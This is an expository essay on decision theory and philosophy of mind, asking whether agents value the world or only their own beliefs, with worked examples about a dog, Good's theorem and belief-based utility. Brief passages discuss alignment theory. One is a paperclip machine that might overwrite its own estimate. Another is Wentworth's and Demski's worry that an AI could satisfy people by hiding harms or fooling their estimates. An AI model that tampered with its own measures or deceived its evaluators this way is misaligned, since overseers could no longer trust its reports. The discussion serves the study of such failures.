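If the agent that cares about both expects to be right nine times in ten, a happy dog has desirability 10 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 9.7. For a truth-lover who expects cheerful letters whatever the dog's mood, a happy dog has desirability 1 and a sad dog has 0. The truth-lover then wants the dog to be happy exactly as much as the agent that cares only about the dog does. If it expected gloomy letters, it would want the dog to be sad. The truth-lover's only basic desire is to be right. Its desire about the dog's mood depends on its beliefs about the letters, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a desire of this kind derived.

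Jeffrey's theory covers only propositions that the agent thinks have some chance of being true, so an agent that is certain it will always be right about the dog has no preferences about the mismatched combinations. Of the two that remain, it prefers the one in which the dog is happy, whether it cares about the dog, the belief or both. Its preferences therefore don't distinguish these three possibilities.

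### Whether the theory can fit anything

If outcomes can include beliefs, it is hard to say what they must exclude. The lecture notes *Utility* point out that no pattern of behaviour can violate expected utility theory by itself, because we can always suppose that the agent has a basic desire to behave that way. A man might pay to press A on odd dates and B on even dates, and explain that he values comforting falsehoods only on odd dates. If we accept his description of the outcomes, his choices are consistent.

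The philosopher John Broome pressed this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs his argument. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. But Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and harmless when he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as different outcomes, the cycle disappears, because he ranks a harmless stay at home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above a cowardly stay at home. Anyone could remove any cycle by splitting outcomes in this way, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

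Broome replies that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require agents to be indifferent when the difference gives no reason to prefer either outcome. Either rule deals with the man who cares about odd dates, unless the date makes some further difference to him or to the dog.

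The reply is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with David Hume that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans hold that a person may prefer anything to anything, as long as the person's preferences are consistent with one another. Broome argues that moderate Humeans can't accept his rules, and that without some such rule, requiring consistency doesn't restrict anyone's preferences.

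Mamou defends the Humeans by separating the task of describing a decision problem from the task of checking the agent's preferences. Describing a problem involves claiming that the description contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim this of a description with three outcomes or of one with four, but not of both. Decision theory applies to his preferences once he has settled on a description, and Mamou thinks a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. This protects the Humean's consistency axioms, but until someone supplies that theory, the man with the odd dates can keep insisting that his description is the right one.

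*Utility* gives a more practical answer. Scientists can seldom test a respectable theory in isolation, so they test it together with background assumptions. We can safely assume, for example, that players in the world chess tournament want to win. In the dog case, we could settle on the four combinations before watching anyone choose. The theory then rules out circular preferences among the four, as well as preferring a coin toss between the buttons to each button. Including beliefs doesn't make the theory empty unless we can add new distinctions whenever a choice doesn't fit.

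### Regret, suspense and comforting falsehood

Regret is the standard case for splitting outcomes. In a problem the economist Allais devised in 1953, you draw one of 100 tickets. You choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. In a second version, the 66 tickets pay nothing whichever option you choose, so the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 option here. If only money matters, these choices conflict with expected utility theory, because the two versions differ only in a prize that both options share.

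One explanation is that winning nothing feels worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. Broome's rule lets us treat "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, since it is reasonable to want to avoid a painful feeling. But the feeling requires a belief about what you gave up. If you know that a drug will make you forget the certain offer before the draw, you have no regret to fear. If you still make both choices, regret can't be the reason. Buchak's theory offers a different explanation, in which $0 has the same value in every gamble but its effect on the gamble's value depends on what else you might have won.

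The four combinations can't represent suspense. Suppose the kennel can truthfully tell you how the dog is either today or on Friday. By Friday evening, the dog's mood and your belief about it will be the same either way, but if you wait, you may spend the week worrying. An outcome therefore has to include your beliefs over time. Broome's rule allows this, because a week of worry is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. But the rule doesn't settle how finely to divide the possibilities, and a week at 50% confidence may feel no different from a week at 51%.

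Suspense also creates a version of Savage's problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern. In their theory, any outcome can be the prize in a lottery with any probability, including certainty. But if you know the odds, you can't be certain to get "good news after a week of thinking it 50% likely", because you would spend the week knowing the news would be good. They also treat a lottery that unfolds in stages as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. Someone who cares about the wait can satisfy the theory only if the wait is part of the outcome.

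In the case of comforting falsehood, Broome's rule surely treats a sad dog that you think is happy and a sad dog that you know is sad as different outcomes. Many people would want to know the truth even if they could do nothing for the dog, and that preference seems reasonable. But the rule doesn't determine which outcome we should prefer. The woman in hospital who accepts her friend's cheerful letters doesn't break Broome's rule by preferring the comfort.

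A critic who calls her irrational needs a further principle, perhaps that comfort is worth nothing when it rests on a false belief. Suppose the critic agrees that comfort from a true belief is worth something, and changes the utilities of the agent that cares about both from 10, 7, 3 and 0 to 10, 7, 0 and 0. The matching gamble is then worth 5 and the mismatching one 3.5. Anyone who values comfort only when it rests on a true belief therefore has preferences that no separable utility function can represent.

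## The argument that agents value only their own representations

A utility function can have a place for the dog's mood only if an agent can care about the dog's mood. bideup's comment on LessWrong suggests an argument that nobody can. When you compare the two buttons, you have no access to either future dog, so you compare two thoughts about it. In steps:

1. Whenever an agent chooses, it compares its present representations of the options.
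2. So what the choice optimises is a present representation.
3. So what the agent values is a present representation.

A representation is anything in an agent that stands for something, such as a belief, a mental image or a number in a computer's memory. bideup suggested the second step and left the third open. Lukas Gloor replied that comparing representations is just how a mind cares about real objects.

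The LessWrong post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* describes a different argument for the third step, based on causation. Your mental state "screens off" the outside world from your decisions, which means that someone who knew your complete mental state could learn nothing more about what you will choose by examining the dog. The inputs to your utility function must therefore be mental states, and you can only choose between anticipated experiences.

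In an older dispute on LessWrong, one side described preference as a ranking of possible worlds, with the agent looking for actions that make the actual world rank as high as possible. An opponent objected that this assumes the point at issue, since the agent may only be determining what it models as the world. The opponent also complained that nobody had explained how an agent gets beyond its own model, except from the standpoint of a second agent who models both the first agent and the world. A thermostat's reading corresponds to the room's temperature, but the thermostat only "prefers" that its sensor match its setting.

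### Choosing by an estimate and wanting a higher one

The first step is hardly controversial. The dog's future mood can't move your finger, and your present thoughts about it can.

The second step depends on what "optimises" means. A shopper who picks the cheapest kettle on a price list uses the list to choose, but she doesn't want the numbers on the list to be low. If she did, she could change them with a pen. You use your forecasts in the same way. Before you touch either button, E0[X | A] is already 0 and E0[X | B] is already 1. You choose B because its forecast is higher, and pressing it affects the dog without raising either number.

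Pressing a button can't improve your present forecasts, because they will be in the past by the time the press has any effect. You can only influence later representations. Someone who wants to hold a more cheerful estimate therefore has to aim at E1[X], and A is the better button for that.

The argument also applies to aiming at a later estimate. You have no access today to what you will believe tomorrow, so you have to rely on a present forecast of it, E0[E1[X]]. If relying on a forecast of the dog's mood shows that you don't really value the mood, relying on a forecast of your belief shows that you don't really value the belief. The argument from causation has the same flaw, because an experience you anticipate hasn't happened yet, and your present state of mind screens it off from your decision as thoroughly as it screens off the dog.

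The third step confuses a representation with what it represents. Philosophers of mind distinguish a thought's vehicle, the physical state that carries it, from its content, which is what the thought is about. When you think that the dog will be happy tomorrow, the vehicle is some pattern of activity in your brain today, while the content is the dog's being happy tomorrow. The first step is about vehicles, because only a vehicle can cause a decision, but a claim about what you value is about content.

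A more careful defender might say that you evaluate your own reaction. You imagine the dog happy, the image pleases you, and you choose the option whose image pleases you most. The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that the pleasantness of ideas moves people to act, but he distinguished the pleasant idea of a state from the idea of a pleasant state. The idea of a happy dog can please you without being an idea of your own pleasure. On this account, pleasure is part of how you evaluate the options, and the dog's mood is what you evaluate. If pleasure were the goal, you could achieve it just as well by continuing to imagine the happy dog without pressing anything.

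The LessWrong side of the argument is right that an agent can check whether it has succeeded only by consulting its model again, so it can never be entirely sure that it got what it wanted. But people can want things they will never be able to check. In a review of his own essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth imagined paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would care whether the names were on the plaque at launch, even though we might never find out if someone had left them off.

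### Egoism and idealism

People have often used a similar argument to defend psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own good. Joel Feinberg examined the argument that every voluntary act is selfish because it comes from the agent's own motives. The premise is trivial, because nobody can act on someone else's motives. Whether an act is selfish depends on what the agent is motivated to achieve. Similarly, agents can choose only by using their own representations, but this doesn't determine what those representations are about.

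Feinberg also argued that egoism leads to a regress. Suppose that every desire were a desire for one's own satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from getting what one desires, so the desire would be for the satisfaction of a desire for satisfaction, and so on, without ever reaching a specific thing to want. The representation argument has a similar problem. To choose based on how good your representation of the dog is, you have to represent that representation and compare it with alternatives. The argument's third step then implies that you value this second representation, and the same reasoning leads to a third.

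Joseph Butler's answer to egoism works less well here. Applied to the dog, his answer is that believing the dog is happy comforts only someone who already cares how the dog is doing. This is usually true, but it only explains where the comfort comes from. A person might begin by caring about the dog and end up wanting the comfort for its own sake.

In 1710, George Berkeley argued in this way that physical objects can't exist outside minds. If you try to conceive of a tree that nobody is thinking of, you fail, because you are thinking of it. The standard answer, which Bertrand Russell gave in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), distinguishes the act of thinking from the object of the thought. The act is in your mind, but the tree need not be, and the situation you conceive doesn't include you. Similarly, a painting can show a deserted beach even though someone had to paint it. Likewise, you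 can want your dog to be happy after your death, when you will have no representations of anything.

This answer shows that a thought can be about something outside the mind without contradiction. It doesn't show that the tree exists or explain what connects the thought to the tree.

### The paperclip machine

Egoism is a claim about human beings, so psychologists can look for evidence about it. The representation argument is meant to apply to anything that makes choices, so one possible agent that values something outside itself would refute it. Contributors to LessWrong have suggested an imaginary machine that makes paperclips as an example. It lists its possible actions, uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips would result from each, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one of these actions is to overwrite its own estimate of how many paperclips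 it has made.

| Option | Present forecast of new paperclips | Forecast of the later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory for a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overwrite the estimate with a trillion | 0 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The machine predicts that changing a number in its memory won't make any paperclips, so it runs the factory. It works entirely with representations, as the first step requires, but it turns down a representation that would score a billion times higher. It can predict that later score accurately, but it doesn't use the prediction to rank its options.

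One critic replied that this depends on how the machine works. A purely feedback-driven machine, like a thermostat for paperclips, would overwrite its estimate because it would predict a huge signal from its own counter. The example's defender dismissed such a machine as too confused to tell its imagination from reality. But the machine may know that overwriting the estimate makes no paperclips and still prefer the higher reading, just as the woman in hospital knows that her friend's letters are no guide to how her dog is. The two machines can agree about every fact and differ only in which column of the table they use.

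The feedback-driven machine shows only that some agents could value their own representations, not that every agent must, as the argument requires. Whether humans are such agents is then a question of fact. The critic thought that a mind built on reinforcement should always accept, and that people who say they would refuse are probably misreading their own motives. The defender answered that most of the world lies outside anyone's head, so most possible minds would care about something other than themselves. Neither argument is strong, because evolution did not pick human motives at random from all the possible ones, and a reward that helped to produce a motive need not be what the motive is for. For example, parents love their children rather than their genes, even though parental love exists because it helped our ancestors to pass on their genes.

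An ordinary thermostat differs from both machines. If you hold a match under its sensor, it will turn off the heating in a cold room. Its single internal state serves for both the room and the sensor, so it cannot prefer a warm room to a warm sensor. The paperclip machine has separate variables for paperclips and for its own estimate, so it can rank actions by either.

You might hope to find the difference in how agents treat evidence. People who love their dogs check on them, and checking can bring bad news. That seems an odd risk to take if all they value is their own picture of the dog. But maximising E0[X] already recommends checking, as it did for the man who waited for a scan before deciding whether to treat his dog. In general, if a test is free, s stands for its possible results and a for the available treatments:

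sum over s of P0(s) × (highest E0[X | a and s]) ≥ highest E0[X | a]

The left side can't be smaller, because whatever the result, you could still give the treatment you would have given without the test. The man would also have waited if he had cared only about being confident later. Using the test therefore doesn't show that you care more about the dog than about the belief. It also doesn't show that you have any access to the dog that bypasses your present forecasts, because you used those forecasts to decide on the test.

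### What makes a preference about dogs

Gloor's reply is sound but incomplete. If an agent cares about real objects by comparing representations, something has to determine which objects it cares about. Suppose a neighbour replaces your dog with a robot that looks and acts exactly like it. Your concept of a dog fits the robot as well as it fitted the animal. The robot's good cheer counts in full if your preference is about whatever fits your concept, and not at all if it is about dogs. Either way, your preference is about the world and not your own mind, because the robot is as much a part of the world as the dog was. But we don't know what X = 1 means until we know which preference you have.

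Externalists about content hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water there has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and a duplicate on that planet could have the same internal states, even though the person was thinking about water and the duplicate about the other liquid. If the planet also had robots where we have dogs, your duplicate's preference would be about robots, while yours would be about dogs because dogs shaped your concept, through the ones you have met and the people who taught you the word. On this account, nobody could discover what you value by examining your representations alone, which makes it even harder to hold that you value the representations themselves.

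An externalist has to explain which of a thought's many causes it is about. Dogs cause dog thoughts by way of light, retinas and nerve signals, which are also regular causes of those thoughts, and a fox at dusk can cause one too. The thought might therefore be about dog-like appearances, or about both dogs and badly lit foxes. Jerry Fodor proposed that it is about dogs because foxes couldn't cause it unless dogs could, whereas dogs could still cause it if foxes couldn't.

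Ruth Millikan used biological function to explain what a representation is about. On her view, it is about the thing it had to correspond to in order to help our ancestors. Critics reply that functions are too imprecise to settle this. A frog snaps at small dark moving specks, most of which are flies, and natural selection would have favoured the snap whether we describe its target as flies, food or specks. Similar imprecision about what you prefer could make a great difference to your choice between the two buttons. If your preference were about dog-like appearances, a convincing forged report could satisfy it, and you would have no reason to press B.

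Externalism also makes it hard for people to know their own preferences. You and your duplicate would press the same buttons and give the same explanations, and neither of you could tell by reflection whether you cared about dogs or robots.

### Caring about ghosts

Causal history is least useful when a concept refers to nothing in the world. Wentworth treats a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most of the variables in the model are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. Your eyes register light, and from this you infer trees, dogs and other people's moods. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on the true values of latent variables, not on the agent's estimates of them. But latent variables belong to a model, and the model may be wrong. People who care about ghosts want the ghosts to be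 happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, Wentworth regards talk of actually satisfying this value as a "type error", which is roughly the mistake of applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. Wentworth raises it because an AI that helps people should serve what they value, not their impressions. An AI that learned people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds might find that they ranked a world with a hidden genocide as highly as a world without one. It might then conclude that they only wanted genocides hidden from them.

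Wentworth also points out that people can value things that they never represent individually. You can value the happiness of a particular stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it. Almost nothing you do makes a predictable difference to that stranger, and to choose well you only need to work out the effects of your options. This is another problem for the third step, because you can value many things that you have never compared.

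The charge of a type error seems too strong in simple cases. If there are no ghosts, your desire that every ghost be happy is satisfied, because no ghost is unhappy, but your desire that there be happy ghosts is not. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) makes the first of these points and then gives a harder example. Suppose that pleasing your ancestors' ghosts is your main reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. If you learned that there were no ghosts, you might keep those values and drop the explanation. You might drop everything you had justified by ghosts and keep only such things as physical pleasure and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have had anyway. Your old concept of a ghost doesn't settle which to do, and you might not trust your first reaction.

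A reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought it left out learning. An agent's model of the world is a starting point that covers many hypotheses, and the agent's utility function has to apply to all of them. The reviewer proposed a rough model containing the things the agent cares about, with a map from every detailed hypothesis to that model. An agent could then aim for dogs to be happy while remaining unsure what dogs are ultimately made of. But the rough model never changes, so an agent whose rough model included ghosts would presumably have to keep finding something in the world to count as a ghost.

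### Carrying a goal over to a new ontology

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) had already studied how a single agent could translate its goal when its ontology, or model of what exists, changes. Suppose an agent wants to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer has any inputs.

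An agent that valued only its own perceptions would avoid this problem because, whichever theory it adopted, it would have the same perceptions to evaluate. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents want changes in the environment, and what the agent perceives is only a proxy for those changes.

Instead, the agent can evaluate each new state by translating it into the old ontology. If U gives the utilities of old states and φ translates new states into old ones, the utility of a new state x is U(φ(x)). If the translation is uncertain, the agent averages the utilities of the possible translations, weighted by their probabilities. De Blanc looks for the translation that brings the two models' predictions closest to agreement. To test a translation, you translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back and compare it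 with the first model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and the other positions have 0, which is surely what the agent wanted.

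Other goals are harder to translate. If the old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would give the new positions utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. An agent that wanted its utility to rise evenly along the corridor would choose 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both sets rank the positions in the same order, but they lead to different choices between gambles, and the old utilities don't determine which set the agent should adopt.

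De Blanc also requires that the translation depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. Suppose the old model has one state in which a dog is happy and another in which it is miserable but always behaves as if it were happy, and the model makes parallel predictions about both. Swapping the two states leaves every prediction the same, so the method gives no basis for choosing a translation that keeps them in place over one that swaps them. That difference matters to someone who wants the dog to be happy and not just to look happy.

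De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models. Agents may often not need it, because the evidence for a new theory tends to show how the old theory's concepts relate to the new one's. The physicists who explained heat as the motion of molecules also worked out which property of that motion a thermometer measures. Similarly, people still cared about one another after they learned that human bodies consist of atoms.

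Demski doubts that translation is the right goal. A concept may have no good counterpart in the new ontology, in which case even the best translation could be bad. Demski gives the example of depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, though people often treat it as a single hidden condition. An AI might understand all of these connections without having a single concept for depression, but that shouldn't lead it to convince people that their depression has gone.

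Demski suggests that the people an AI is helping should ask whether its estimates track how depressed they really are, as they understand depression. Testing the AI by comparing its estimates with their own would be a mistake, because it could pass by fooling them. They might also trust its estimates more than their own, as they might trust those of a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for work on depression.

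The same approach offers a partial answer about the dog. Your preference can be about the dog's mood rather than your estimate of it, partly because you recognise that your estimate might be wrong and a vet's might be better. The answer is only partial because, as Demski accepts, a hidden variable may not objectively exist. In that case, only our own standards can determine what counts as a better estimate of it, and those standards may conflict or leave the question unsettled.

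### Expectations without worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski had gone further and questioned whether an agent needs a utility function over worlds at all. Demski argues against a view called reductive utility, which holds that an agent's beliefs are about possible physical states of the universe and that a computable function assigns a utility to each state. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

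As an alternative, Demski sketches a version of Richard Jeffrey's theory that draws on axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Its propositions can be about dogs as well as quarks, and they don't have to add up to complete worlds, because the agent may always be able to add further detail. There also doesn't have to be a utility function over worlds that the agent's desirabilities estimate. Demski's own position, which relies more on logical induction, also does without such a function. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy for a bookmaker to exploit.

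This leaves the agent with only its own evaluations, but it doesn't concede the representation argument, because "the dog is happy" and "I will believe that the dog is happy" are still different propositions. An agent can want the first to be true without caring about the second for its own sake. The paperclip machine would still refuse to overwrite its estimate. The agent loses only a complete score for the world that its evaluations could get right or wrong.

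Demski illustrates the advantage with a different button, which you can push on any day. You get 10 units of utility if you ever push it and −10 if you never do. No program can always compute this utility from a record of the whole future, because if the button is never pushed, the program will never finish checking. But an agent only needs to estimate the probability that it will push the button. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 50% to never pushing it, 25% to pushing it on the first day, 12.5% to pushing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a push and −6 after two.

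A reviewer of Demski's proposal replied that the probabilities may also be impossible to compute. Suppose a randomly chosen computer program determines when the button goes down. If the program stops after n steps, the button goes down on day n, and if it never stops, the button never goes down. You can find out whether the button goes down on day n by running the program for n steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no computer can calculate exactly. The reviewer also argued that agents can handle changes of ontology without giving up utility functions. Demski later admitted that making computability part of the reductive view had set up a false dichotomy.

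The reviewer also complained that the proposal doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions. This matters for the robot dog, because Jeffrey's theory starts with propositions and assumes that what they are about is already settled. If nothing settles whether your thought "the dog is happy" could be true of the robot, the theory can represent how much you want it to be true but not what would make it true.

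## Utility that depends on beliefs and the demand for information

The man who waited for a scan before treating his dog would have waited even if he had cared only about being confident later, because each extra point of confidence was worth the same to him. But if losing ten points of confidence hurts someone more than gaining ten points pleases them, they may turn down free evidence that would lead to a better treatment.

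Economists call utility belief-based when it depends directly on what a person believes. In *Belief-Based Utility*, Matthew Rabin (2018) writes ordinary utility as U(c), where c is an outcome such as a meal or an income, and belief-based utility as U(c, p), where p is the person's current or recent beliefs. In the ordinary model, which Rabin describes as "beliefs over utility, not utility over beliefs", beliefs affect choices only by weighting the utilities of possible outcomes in an expected utility.

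A poisonous meal will make you ill whether or not you suspect it, and a harmless one can make you miserable for an evening if you think it was poisonous. The ordinary model accounts for the illness but not the misery. It could account for the misery too if the outcome included the belief, as the four combinations of mood and belief included a belief about the dog. From here on, an ordinary agent is one that maximises expected utility over outcomes that don't include its own beliefs.

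### How beliefs left economics and came back

Molnar and Loewenstein point out in *Thoughts and Players* that most of the sources of pleasure and pain Jeremy Bentham listed were mental rather than material, such as the pleasures of memory, expectation and a good reputation. Adam Smith thought that people work mainly to win other people's attention and approval. Economists continued to treat beliefs as a source of utility until the middle of the twentieth century, when they began to describe people as getting the most they can from limited money and time. They could measure the prices and consumption of goods such as food and housing, but they didn't know the price of a belief or what limits people face in forming one. George Stigler, who pioneered the economics of information, assumed that people value information only because it helps them make better decisions.

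The older view began to return in the late 1970s and early 1980s. George Akerlof and William Dickens described workers in a dangerous industry who choose to believe that accidents are unlikely, because taking precautions would keep reminding them of the danger. This belief makes them feel safer but raises their risk of an accident. In "The Mind as a Consuming Organ", Thomas Schelling argued that people consume good news, memories and thoughts of their children's health much as they consume goods.

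Molnar and Loewenstein present utility that depends on beliefs as a return to Bentham, which is only partly right. A pleasant belief automatically counted towards utility in Bentham's sense, but economists using the modern sense have to decide whether beliefs belong in the utility function. To decide that, they need evidence from what people choose.

Molnar and Loewenstein also suggest how such preferences might have evolved. People whom others admire are more likely to survive and have children, and someone who enjoys believing that others admire them will try to earn admiration. But they could get the same enjoyment with less effort by fooling themselves, so this preference helps them survive and reproduce only if something keeps their beliefs fairly close to reality. On this account, people have belief-directed preferences because satisfying them usually required our ancestors to change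 the world.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ordinary agent

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an ordinary agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. This holds if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and expects to do so. Evidence is free if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get it, and getting it doesn't affect how well any of the agent's options would turn out.

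Suppose a dog is scratching, and your credence is 0.4 that it has an infection and 0.6 that it has an allergy. Antibiotics have utility 10 if it has an infection and 4 if it has an allergy. A new diet has utility 2 if it has an infection and 8 if it has an allergy. If you have to decide now, antibiotics have expected utility 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the diet has 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6.

A free blood test is positive for 75% of infections and 25% of allergies. You therefore give probability 0.3 to having both an infection and a positive result, 0.15 to an allergy and a positive result, 0.1 to an infection and a negative result, and 0.45 to an allergy and a negative result. The table multiplies each probability by the utility of the treatment and adds up the products for each result.

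| Treatment | If the test is positive | If the test is negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| New diet | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Better treatment for each result | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

The totals in the first two rows are the expected utilities of deciding now. In the bottom row, you read the result first and then choose the treatment with the larger number in that column. Each entry in the bottom row is therefore at least as large as the entries above it, and so is the row's total. The same proof works for any number of treatments, results and states. The earlier inequality for free tests is the case where utility equals X.

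If some treatment is at least as good as the others whatever the test result, reading the result before choosing gains nothing, and an ordinary agent doesn't care whether it hears the result. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with the same theorem and extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the test strip in bad light.

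In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's general conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition, in the first line of the proof, is that utility depends only on the act and the state of the world. The table therefore assigns utility 8 to an allergic dog on a new diet whether you know about the allergy or are still worrying about an infection. If the worry matters to you, the entries in the table are wrong.

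### The shape of comfort

Suppose there is nothing you can do for the dog, and your utility is a function g of your credence p that it is well. You expect any evidence to be reported honestly, and you expect to update on it properly, so your later credence will on average equal your present one. Your only choice is whether to keep your present credence or exchange it for a gamble between a higher one and a lower one.

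Your attitude to that gamble depends on the shape of g. If g is concave, each extra point of confidence adds less utility than the last. Rabin's example is a choice between staying at a credence of 0.7 and taking an even chance of 0.6 or 0.8. If g is the square root of p, staying put has utility 0.8367 and the gamble averages 0.8345, so you avoid the news. If g is convex, each extra point adds more utility than the last, so you seek the news. With g equal to the square of p, staying put has utility 0.49 and the gamble averages 0.50. If g is a straight line, you have no reason to seek or avoid news for its own sake.

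The ordinary agent's demand for evidence also comes from a convex function. If p is your credence that the scratching dog has an infection, antibiotics have expected utility 4 + 6p and the diet has 8 − 6p. Each is a straight line, but the expected utility of the better treatment follows the diet's line down to p = 1/3 and then the antibiotics' line up, forming a V. The bend comes from having a choice of treatments, since with only one the line would be straight and the test would have no value.

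The truth-lover, who loses the square of its error, seeks information too. If its credence is p, it expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which adds up to p(1 − p). Its expected utility is therefore:

−p(1 − p) = p² − p

Honest evidence doesn't change the average of p, so the second term doesn't affect which evidence the agent prefers. If nothing else depends on the information, a truth-lover will make the same choices about what to learn as someone with utility p², who enjoys feeling sure that the dog is well. The truth-lover has a relational preference and the other agent has a belief-directed one, but you can't tell them apart by watching which reports they read.

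### A worker who avoids finding out

Rabin, drawing on work by Botond Kőszegi, shows how a concave function can affect a decision. Henrik can take a job making widgets. His utility is his wage, minus his effort, plus 3 times the square root of his credence p that he has a talent for the work. If he takes the job, he finds out for certain whether he is talented. He earns 1 if he is and 31/48 (about 0.646) if he isn't, and the effort lowers his utility by 0.001. If he refuses, he earns nothing, makes no effort and learns nothing.

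Utility of working = p × (1 + 3) + (1 − p) × 31/48 − 0.001

Utility of refusing = 3 × √p

At p = 1/9, working has utility 0.444 + 0.574 − 0.001 = 1.0175 and refusing has utility 3 × 1/3 = 1, so Henrik takes the job. At p = 1/4, working has utility 1 + 0.484 − 0.001 = 1.483 and refusing has utility 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so he turns it down even though he is now more confident in his talent.

We can see why by separating the job's pay from its effect on his self-image. If he refuses, his self-image is worth 3√p. If he works, it is worth 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 3p on average. So finding out lowers its average value by 3(√p − p).

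| Credence in his talent | Expected wage minus effort | Expected cost of finding out | Net gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.684 | 0.667 | +0.018 |
| 1/4 | 0.733 | 0.750 | −0.017 |

Both figures rise between the two rows, but the cost rises faster. The cost is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, since Henrik then has nothing to learn, and highest at p = 1/4. The square root climbs steeply near zero, so even a small hope of being talented is worth a lot to him, and he loses it if the news is bad. With these wages, he refuses the job if his credence is between about 0.13 and 0.29 and takes it otherwise. Without the self-image term, he would always take it, because even for an untalented worker the wage far outweighs the effort.

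If his self-image were worth 3p² instead, finding out would benefit him by 3(p − p²) on average. At p = 1/4 that is 0.563, so he would take the job even if the effort cost 1.2, which is more than his expected wage of 0.734. Rabin notes that excess demand for information is harder to detect than avoidance. An ordinary agent also accepts free evidence, so only someone who gives up more for evidence than it is worth for making decisions reveals the taste.

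Henrik may not be able to stay ignorant. Rabin imagines a friend, Bjorn, who wants the best for Henrik, knows whether he is talented and can tell him. Rabin raises the weight on self-image from 3 to 10,000 and sets Henrik's credence at 1/4. If Henrik is talented, Bjorn will say so, because the news will delight him. Henrik knows this, so he will take Bjorn's silence to mean that he has no talent. He finds out either way, which lowers the average value of his self-image from 5,000 to 2,500. Bjorn does the kindest thing he can in each case, but Henrik would have been better off on average with a friend who knew nothing.

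### The wait before the news

Henrik may never learn the truth, but people usually learn it eventually and may care when. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for agents that care about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the kennel can tell you either today or on Friday whether your dog is well, and you think the chances are even. No utility function on payoffs alone can explain why you would prefer one day to the other.

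In a simple version of their model, you first value each position you might be in tonight at the expected utility of what will follow. If a well dog has utility 1 and an ill one 0, these values are 1 after good news, 0 after bad news and 0.5 if you are still waiting. You then apply a second function, h, to each value and average the results. If h squares the values, hearing today is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.25. If h takes their square roots, hearing today is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.71. Feelings are not part of the model, and you can't tell from the shape of h why you want to know.

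In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) model agents whose utility depends partly on feelings, such as anxiety, that they have before uncertainty resolves. The theory applies expected utility to lotteries over psychological states as well as material outcomes. Caplin and Leahy use a portfolio example to show that anticipation could affect asset prices, and they note that it can make people's plans inconsistent over time.

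Anxiety explains why someone might want to wait, but it doesn't necessarily predict any new choices. Suppose tonight's credence p brings you a feeling worth g(p), in addition to the dog's health. Your expected utility is then the average of p + g(p), and calling that sum h(p) gives the kennel formula again. In *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, Dillenberger and Raymond (2020) prove more generally that any preference about when to learn that Caplin and Leahy's theory can represent also fits the broader class of timing models that grew out of Kreps and Porteus. An observer who sees only those choices could therefore describe the same person as anxious or as having a taste for late news.

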